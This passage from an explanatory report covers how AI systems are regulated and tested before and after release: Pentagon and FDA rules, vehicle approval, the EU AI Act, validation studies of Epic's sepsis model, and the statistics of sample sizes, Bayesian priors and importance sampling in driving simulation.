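Directive 3000.09 is the most specific of these. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Developers must verify and validate each system and test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before troops receive them. Some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt from this requirement, and the deputy secretary can waive it for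 urgent military need.

The directive governs weapons, so it may not apply to a program that only finds objects in images, even if a commander later orders a strike on one of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Defense Department, gives the example of Maven, which identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to anything unusual. A broader policy called Responsible AI covers such tools. It comprises ethical principles from 2020, six tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. A Pentagon manual from December 2024 also covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

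The Pentagon's responsible AI tenets call for verification and real-time monitoring, but they are not binding instructions. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, describes their source as a memo. Her team surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close.

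The department has few people to close them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, and the responsible division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. A council meant to help parts of the department solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Meanwhile, the January 2026 AI strategy prioritised speed.

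The intelligence principles, published in 2020, commit agencies to aims such as objectivity, accountability and human judgement. They set no pass mark for a translation or a summary. Britain's equivalent for defence is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout its life and makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that teams assess and control its risks. The ministry makes the decision itself, as the department does under the American rules.

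The public can read most of these policies but few of the results. The Defense Department counted 378 AI uses in February 2026, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to list them individually, and intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory or report their waivers. Error rates, test reports and the outcomes of weapons reviews generally stay secret. Some of this secrecy is justified because an opponent who knows which images a system misreads can exploit the weakness. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether any particular tool is fit for an analyst to use.

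### Medical devices

Companies need authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell most devices of moderate or high risk. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device of its choice that is already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the company must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

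For example, the maker of a program that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans might run it on recorded scans and compare the results with those of an earlier program. Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical trial. Novel devices of low or moderate risk go through a separate review process, and the riskiest devices generally need full approval, with stronger clinical evidence.

This is the "no worse than current practice" rule with another product as the benchmark, and it has a similar weakness. If each new program may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, sensitivity could fall from 90 to 80 per cent after five generations, even though each comparison looked reasonable. FDA reviewers can object before that happens, but equivalence alone neither prevents it nor establishes that the first program helped patients. Guidance on choosing predicates and on using clinical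 data in 510(k) applications was still "under construction" in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices that covers what companies should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life, including monitoring after release. Tarver, the agency's device chief, said in April 2026 that developers have to train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in the same population, according to MedTech Dive. A hospital serving mostly elderly patients would learn little from good results in younger ones.

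The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA moved it from the second-priority list, where it had spent a year, to the top priorities for finalising over the next 12 months. Even final guidance is not legally enforceable, though companies have good reason to follow it. The FDA has already finalised guidance on agreeing future changes to an AI device in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

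US law does not class software for clinicians as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on such software, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. Under the old guidance, the FDA generally treated a program as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

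Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that documentation software offering a diagnostic recommendation may qualify for the exemption from review if a clinician stays involved. It no longer qualifies if it analyses the underlying image or bases its diagnosis on sources that are not well understood and accepted. A program that drafts a conclusion from a radiologist's written findings could therefore avoid review, but one that reads the scan could not. As with federal hiring, the exemption rests on the assumption that the human checks the output properly.

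Hospitals also build their own AI. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for systems that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both regulating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. His position makes sense, because a hospital that adjusts a model for its own patients may know them better than a manufacturer does, but it also evaluates its own work.

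### Vehicles

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets federal safety standards and can then sell it without prior approval. The standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none requires a test of how well software drives. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

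A company that wants to leave out a steering wheel or another required part can apply for a federal exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. States add their own rules. California, for example, requires permits for testing and for commercial deployment, so a robotaxi company may have to convince state officials of something federal regulators don't ask about.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving. The vehicle must be capable of travelling "safely and legally" by itself. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how the authorised vehicle drives, and it can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. After authorisation, the government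 monitors the vehicle's performance and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The full scheme is not due until the second half of 2027. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under separate permits. Officials can learn from these pilot services before they have to assess large fleets, though the passengers and pedestrians involved bear some of the risk.

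UN rules also require approval first. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents and safety management and has the system tested on a track and on public roads. The system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. A 2022 amendment raised the system's maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The UN forum then set June 2026 as its target for broader rules on automated driving, built around the manufacturer's assurance case. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind these approvals.

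### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies one set of duties across many fields. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, achieve appropriate accuracy, and monitor their systems after release. Public authorities that use such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

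Developers of benefits tools generally check their own compliance, while an independent body checks the compliance of many medical devices. A benefits tool labelled "high-risk" may therefore reach claimants without any outsider having examined it.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses, such as public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The 2024 Act placed many medical devices in the second group. The Act leaves cars and civil aircraft largely to their own sectors' laws and excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

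A listed system can also be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Software that sorts incoming letters might qualify, but the claims tool in the previous section would not, because it recommends denials. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

### Evidence before release or after it

People who want lighter approval rules point out that delay also does harm. If a screening program would find 50 cancers a year that doctors now miss, a two-year approval process would deny 100 patients an earlier diagnosis. But if the program would instead miss 50 cancers a year that doctors would have found, and monitoring took two years to reveal it, early release would also harm 100 patients. The right choice depends on how likely the program is to be better and how fast anyone would notice if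 it were worse.

Devices built on generative AI are hard to test in advance because their outputs vary. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA asks whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also raises the possibility of assessing these devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. It requested public feedback on the paper (FDA, 2026), and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

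Checks after release work best when errors are visible and the operator can correct them quickly. Cars meet both conditions fairly well. Texas officials could count Waymo's illegal passes of school buses, and the company could update its whole fleet. But the children near those buses had not agreed to take part in a test, and the recall did not prevent the later error in Austin.

Errors in benefits tools can be hard to detect. A person who loses food aid and doesn't appeal may never appear in the error figures, so the agency could think the tool is more accurate than it is. Errors in intelligence analysis can also stay hidden. Because these errors are harder to see than a car's, both uses need more evidence before release than a comparison with cars might suggest, even though a wrong summary looks less dangerous than a crash.

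Testing before approval can't reproduce everything that will happen on the road or in a clinic, so a regulator who demands certainty will approve nothing. Careful testing doesn't always slow adoption. The Defense Department argues for Responsible AI on the grounds that people adopt systems faster when they trust them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as "operationally effective AI".

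The case for early release is weakest where nobody has the staff or records to check the system later. A promise to monitor means little from an office with three of its ten posts filled, or from an agency that can't produce records of its data tests. A regulator who accepts less evidence before release should first decide what the operator will measure, who will see the results, and which result will require withdrawing the system.

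## Tests on recorded cases and how many are needed

The agency can run its claims tool on old benefit claims before the tool affects anyone, and a computer can process years of claims in a weekend. But it is easy to design a test that makes a system look better than it is, and a small test reveals little about rare errors.

### Building the test

The test cases should resemble the claims the tool will face. The simplest way is to draw cases at random from recent claims within the approved operating conditions, separately for each language. Appeal files are less representative because they leave out everyone who accepted a wrong denial, although they have the advantage that a referee has already studied them.

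If only 20 claimants in 1,000 are ineligible, a random sample of 1,000 hardly tests whether the tool can spot them, so testers sometimes add more ineligible claimants than the natural mix contains. This doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity, because each describes only one of the two groups, but it does distort the share of denials that are wrong. In the first section's invented group of 1,000, half of the tool's recommended denials were wrong. On a test set of 500 eligible and 500 ineligible people, the same tool would recommend 500 denials, and only a tenth would be wrong. A supplier who quoted the lower figure would be accurate about the test set but would mislead the agency about the share of wrong denials to expect in its own office.

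Next, experienced reviewers decide the correct answers without seeing the tool's output. Suppose 2 per cent of the people they label eligible are in fact ineligible. A perfect tool would recommend denying those people, so the testers would record a wrongful-denial rate of 2 per cent and the tool would fail a 1 per cent limit. Testers can re-examine each apparent error, but if they stop there, they correct only the labels that count against the tool. They also need to recheck some claims on which the tool and the reviewers agreed, since both may have been wrong.

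The developers must not train the system on the test cases, or it may reproduce answers from its training data. Testers should also keep all of one person's documents together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the system might be trained on a claimant's January application and then tested on nearly the same documents.

Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. If a developer submits 20 versions of a tool, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. That figure assumes independent results, and versions of one tool usually share some faults, but the risk remains. An agency can reduce it by keeping the final test set to itself and using it once.

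In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. They trained a model on about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. They calculated the minimum sample size, left the model unchanged during the test and hid its scores from clinicians. They reported results by sex, race, ethnicity, type of visit and type of hospital.

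### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a regularly updated score for sepsis risk. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

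*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's internal documents and studies with other health systems had given 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, with about one alert in eight correct.

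Much of the gap came from the reference answers. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but the definition wasn't clinically meaningful.

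Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team but was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

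A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could only have increased the number of missed cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument, because the model's purpose is to find people whom doctors overlook. Still, the hospital would have had to deal with 6,971 alerted stays to find them, about 38 for each patient.

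A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital exposed the leaked data more clearly. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record from which the model calculates its score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time over whole hospital stays. The figure fell to 62 per cent with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than chance, with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The scores apparently reflected what doctors already suspected, so they were of little use as a warning.

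### Later tests of the same model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients and which is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUC stayed at 0.80 or above when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

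The second version also needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied the higher threshold could miss many patients whom the lower one would catch.

The 60 per cent figure excludes some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the test at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases there. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the scores the model can produce, but a hospital manager also needs to know how many patients get no usable warning.

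The definition of sepsis is unsettled. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same visits. Under a research definition, sepsis occurred in 2.9 per cent of visits and the AUC was 0.89. Under a definition from hospital quality reporting, the figures were 1.2 per cent and 0.94, and under the third they were 2.0 per cent and 0.85. Yet at any given threshold, a larger share of alerts was correct under the research definition than under the quality-reporting one. A buyer who compares two suppliers' AUCs without checking their definitions may therefore choose the worse model.

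Researchers also have to decide which scores to count. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a three-day hospital stay produces nearly 300 scores. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The common method takes each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. It gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. However, this method leaves out any false alarms that septic patients set off before those eight hours.

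The team then tested how well the model predicted, hour by hour, whether sepsis would follow within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They also simulated silencing the alarm for eight hours after it sounds, a common remedy for too many alerts, and the AUC fell to 0.53. These results come from one hospital group that had not retrained the model, and hour-by-hour results elsewhere were better. The per-patient figure may still suit a hospital that wants a daily list of people to watch, but a nurse who has to answer each alarm needs the hourly figure.

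### How many cases are enough

Suppose the claims tool wrongly recommends denial for a share *p* of eligible claimants. The chance that it handles one randomly chosen eligible claim without this error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it handles *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency wants a tool this bad to pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. In general, if *C* is the required confidence, then

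(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives the smallest error-free test:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For the wrongful-denial limit, *p* is 0.01 and *C* is 0.95. The answer is 298.1, so the test needs 299 eligible claims. At 95 per cent confidence, dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same number. A limit of one in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 claims with no wrongful denials.

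To test a 1 per cent limit on wrongful approvals, the agency also needs claims from 299 ineligible people. If one claimant in ten is ineligible, a random sample would need about 2,990 claims to include that many.

Requiring an error-free test also rejects many good tools. A tool that wrongly denies only 0.3 per cent of eligible people has a 41 per cent chance of processing 299 claims without an error. The agency can allow for this by permitting an error or two in a larger test.

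| Wrongful denials allowed | Eligible claims needed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |

It has to choose a row before the test begins. Testers might otherwise plan for 299 claims, find one error and then continue to 473, hoping to find no more. A tool with a true error rate of 1 per cent would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

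For a tool approved in five languages, the agency needs 299 claims in each, or 1,495 in total. Splitting 299 claims across the five languages would not be enough, because 60 error-free Vietnamese claims would show only that the error rate for Vietnamese speakers is below about 5 per cent. A tool with a true error rate of 0.3 per cent would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of passing all five tests if no errors were allowed, and still only about an 18 per cent chance if two errors were allowed in each language.

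### What the public record contains

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a system on the market has passed a test of this size. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these summaries, 368 described the type of study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Sensitivity appeared in 166 summaries and specificity in 152. Only 60 gave separate results for groups such as men and women.

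In the 323 summaries that reported a sample size, the median was 300, and a quarter of the tests had 135 participants or fewer. The median is not directly comparable to the 299 calculated above, because a medical test set includes both sick and healthy people, and only the sick ones can show how often the device misses the disease. If 30 of 300 patients have the disease and the device finds all of them, the result supports a miss rate below about 10 per cent. Developers can support a lower rate by including extra sick patients, but this creates the problem of an artificial mix.

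The FDA's reviewers may have seen more than the public summaries contain, so a thin summary doesn't prove the testing was thin. Reporting has also improved in some ways. About 19 per cent of devices cleared since 2021 came with separate results for different groups, compared with 2.5 per cent of earlier ones. But the share with published safety-assessment results fell from 37 to 13 per cent.

### Running the same case again

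If a tool's recommendations vary from run to run, running each of 299 claims once still tests the average error rate, since a claimant would also get one run. But it doesn't show how the errors are spread across claimants. An average of 1 per cent could mean that the tool always fails the same one claimant in 100, or that it fails one claimant in ten a tenth of the time. In the first case, staff may be able to identify what those claims have in common and send them to a caseworker. In the second, whether the tool fails a given claimant in that tenth of eligible claimants is a matter of chance. Testers can distinguish the two only by running the same claims repeatedly.

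The formula above also gives the number of repeats. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs on one run in ten, testers must run each claim 29 times, or 8,671 runs for 299 claims. This is practical when a computer can compare each recommendation with the correct answer. It is much less practical when an expert has to read each output, such as an intelligence summary, and testers may then repeat only a sample of cases.

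Repeating cases can't replace testing new ones. Running 30 claims ten times each produces 300 results, but they cover only 30 people's circumstances. The agency should also decide before testing whether one bad run of a claim counts as a failure or whether it will judge the average across runs.

Medical device manufacturers already make a related check on measurements. The maker of THINQ, one of the devices that Lin and colleagues reviewed, compared the software's results with experts' labels on brain images. It also used test-retest images, which are repeat scans of the same person, to check whether the results were reproducible.

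### Counting miles instead of claims

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a case and each death as a failure. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report came out, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

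That is the most favourable case, because a real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the driving distance needed to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent, and the distance needed to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
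| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate is similar to humans' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is truly 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But one obstacle is that a company can't put 10,000 cars on the road until somebody has decided that they are safe enough, so the data from those miles isn't available for that decision.

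Peter Bishop, a reliability engineer, suggested counting crashes instead. In a 2016 mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, he argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and that about a million miles would be enough, which a hundred cars could drive in a year. This is far more practical but assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. A car that avoids hundreds of minor collisions but fails to see a pedestrian at night would do well on Bishop's measure.

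Crash counts are also less reliable than death counts. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that people fail to report 60 per cent of crashes to the authorities, so a company that records every minor crash will seem less safe than it is when compared with human drivers. The human death rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car that only matched that rate would have been much less safe than human drivers by 2013.

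### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the cases as independent. If the 299 eligible claims contain payslips in only 30 layouts, about ten claims to each, and the tool either always or never reads a given layout correctly, the agency has in effect tested only 30 cases. A tool that fails on 1 per cent of the layouts in use then has about a 74 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent. Consecutive miles on one motorway in the same weather are not independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method in which the assessor states how likely it is that one result affects the next. A simpler precaution is to draw claims from many employers and limit the number from each.

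The system must also stay the same throughout the test. If a developer retrains the tool after 200 error-free claims, the next 99 test a different tool. The same applies if a supplier updates the underlying language model without telling the agency. Strictly, the test would have to start again after every change, which may be tolerable for 299 claims but is unworkable for 275 million miles.

Finally, the test has to represent future use. Miles driven in dry, sunny suburbs provide little evidence of how safely a car will drive in snow. A fleet may have an excellent record because it avoids difficult junctions, and that record no longer applies once the company lifts the restriction. None of these problems affects the calculation, which gives 299 whether or not the claims are a fair sample.

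### Starting with prior evidence

The formula ignores what the assessor knew before the test. A Bayesian method takes this into account by having her state her initial confidence, which the results then raise or lower. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version for self-driving cars. The assessor needs to state little more than the failure rate the engineers aimed for and how confident she is that they achieved it. If the test produces no failures, the method assumes that, if the engineers missed their target, the true failure rate is at the acceptable limit, the possibility that takes the most testing to rule out.

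Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the claims tool's true error rate is 0.1 per cent or lower. Her odds are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. A tool with a 0.1 per cent error rate has a 0.999 probability of getting an eligible claim right, and a tool at the 1 per cent limit has a 0.990 probability. Each success therefore multiplies her odds by 0.999/0.990, or about 1.009, and the odds pass 19 to 1 after 83 successes. If she starts only 10 per cent confident, she needs 569 successes, nearly twice as many as the ordinary formula requires.

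Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The engineers' target was to make the cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If there was already 90 per cent confidence that they had met this target, 69 million miles would be enough. With 10 per cent confidence, it would take 476 million miles. Confidence in meeting the target might come from a simple conventional backup system that engineers have verified separately.

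The difference of some 400 million miles gives a developer a strong motive to start at 90 per cent. The regulator should ask what evidence supports that figure, such as how often earlier systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. Zhao and colleagues warn against choosing a starting distribution because it is mathematically convenient. Such a distribution can add unjustified assumptions, and a test with few failures does little to correct them. An assumption that is cautious for one question may be optimistic for another. Prior confidence doesn't always shorten the test. In their example with 43 deaths, their method required about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for the conventional calculation.

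This caution can also fail when records are poor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its planned move. In their example, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

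Prior evidence can carry over to a new software version, but only if the assessor is nearly certain that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after the old version has driven its 69 million miles, the new version needs about 19 million more if the assessor is 99 per cent confident that it is at least as safe. If she is only 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed, because she no longer has any direct reason to believe that the new version meets the target. Few companies could drive that far between updates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulated driving without failures could raise her starting confidence, but it can do so only to the extent that she can trust the simulator.

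## Simulated driving: building, searching and validating the tests

A developer can repeat a near-miss in a simulator a thousand times at slightly different speeds, and nobody gets hurt if the software makes a mistake. Waymo (2026) claims that its driving system has covered billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a driver. The value of the simulated miles as evidence depends on which situations they contained and how closely the simulated cars, people and sensors matched real ones.

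### The parts of a simulation

A test starts with a scenario, which consists of a road layout, the other road users and what each does over the next few seconds. Developers take scenarios from crash records, road logs and expert design. Crash records show how real collisions happen, but they leave out many minor crashes and rarely give the exact movements beforehand. Logs from instrumented cars record exact movements but contain few crashes.

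To fill the gaps, engineers systematically combine types of road, road user and manoeuvre, then remove combinations that can't produce a conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two vehicles that approach from opposite directions and both turn right. Engineers also add complications, such as low sun or a parked van that hides a pedestrian.

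The other road users in a simulation can replay a log of a real drive. This works until the software under test does something the recorded car didn't do. If it brakes where the recorded car didn't, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and drives into it, although a human driver would probably have slowed down. Simulated road users that react avoid this problem, but the result depends on a model of human behaviour. Waymo used such models in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) to estimate what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over. It calibrated the models on real collisions and near-collisions. Each model gave a single response to a given situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary.

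Next, the simulator supplies the sensor data. Some simulators instead give the software a perfect list of nearby objects, which tests its decisions but not whether it can detect a cyclist at dusk. Recorded data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, include the noise of real sensors. They become less useful as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route, because the recording doesn't show the street from those positions. Developers can also generate the sensor data entirely by computer.

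The driving software then runs as it would in the car, but a simulator can pause the simulated world until the software finishes calculating, which would make the software seem faster than it is. Waymo therefore gives each software module a delay long enough that the module exceeds it only 5 per cent of the time on real roads. Small delays can decide whether a car stops in time, because at 30 miles an hour it travels about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

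Finally, the testers need a measure of the outcome. A count of collisions doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a fatal crash. Kusano and colleagues therefore also estimate the probability of serious injury from the impact, and count events where it exceeds 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, 10 per cent for most people on foot or on two wheels, and 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians. They don't count the risk that the car swerves to avoid one road user and is then hit by another, so software that swerves a lot could look safer than it is.

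### Importance sampling

Feng, Sun and colleagues report in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles. A simulator that draws ordinary traffic at random will therefore simulate hundreds of thousands of uneventful miles for each crash. Deaths are much rarer, which is why Kalra and Paddock estimated that testing would need 275 million miles.

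Importance sampling saves most of that driving. Testers make dangerous situations more common than they are in real traffic, then reduce the weight of each crash to compensate. The estimated chance of a crash per drive is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of simulated drives, and *xᵢ* describes everything that happens around the car in drive *i*. *I(xᵢ)* is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of drive *i* is *p(xᵢ)* in real traffic and *q(xᵢ)* in the test. The symbol Σ means the testers add up the results of all *N* drives.

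Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000. The software crashes in 2 per cent of these cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is two per million drives. A random sample of 1,000 drives would probably contain no sharp cut-in at all. The tester instead puts one into half of the drives and leaves everything else as it is in real traffic. She can expect 500 cut-ins and ten crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is

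p̂ = (1/1,000) × 10 × 0.0002 = 0.000002

This is the correct rate. Random simulation would need about five million drives to produce ten crashes.

The method needs an accurate *p*. If sharp cut-ins really happen on one drive in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. The tester must also give every situation in which the car might crash some chance of being simulated. If she simulated only cut-ins, she would miss crashes with any other cause.

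Unexpected crashes can also make the estimate unstable. In this example, a single crash on an ordinary drive would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate a thousandfold. The tester would then have to run many more ordinary drives to find out whether the crash was a fluke.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

Real traffic has many vehicles moving at once, so it is hard to choose by hand which situations to make more common. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. Most of the simulated vehicles behaved like human drivers in recorded data. At selected moments, the network could make one of them do something dangerous, such as cut in front of the car under test.

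Almost every moment of driving is harmless, which gives a network little to learn from, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data. In a preliminary experiment this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. The same method failed when it used all the data.

They then compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

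| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The track tests used a Lincoln saloon with open-source driving software. The car drove on a real track but responded to virtual vehicles, so its crashes with them did no damage.

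In the first setting, the car crashed on 3.21 of every 1,000 drives in the trained traffic and 1.58 of every ten million in the ordinary traffic. The first rate is about 20,000 times the second, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test. The researchers ran 234 million ordinary drives to make this comparison. It was worthwhile because another version of their training method caused more and more crashes as it learned, yet underestimated the crash rate.

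These savings are impressive, but they don't reduce the 275 million miles to a few thousand. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because on average it equals the result from ordinary simulated traffic. If that traffic differs from real traffic, the faster method reproduces the error. They varied the road layout and other vehicles' movements but left out conditions such as weather, and they measured crashes rather than deaths.

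### Searching for likely failures

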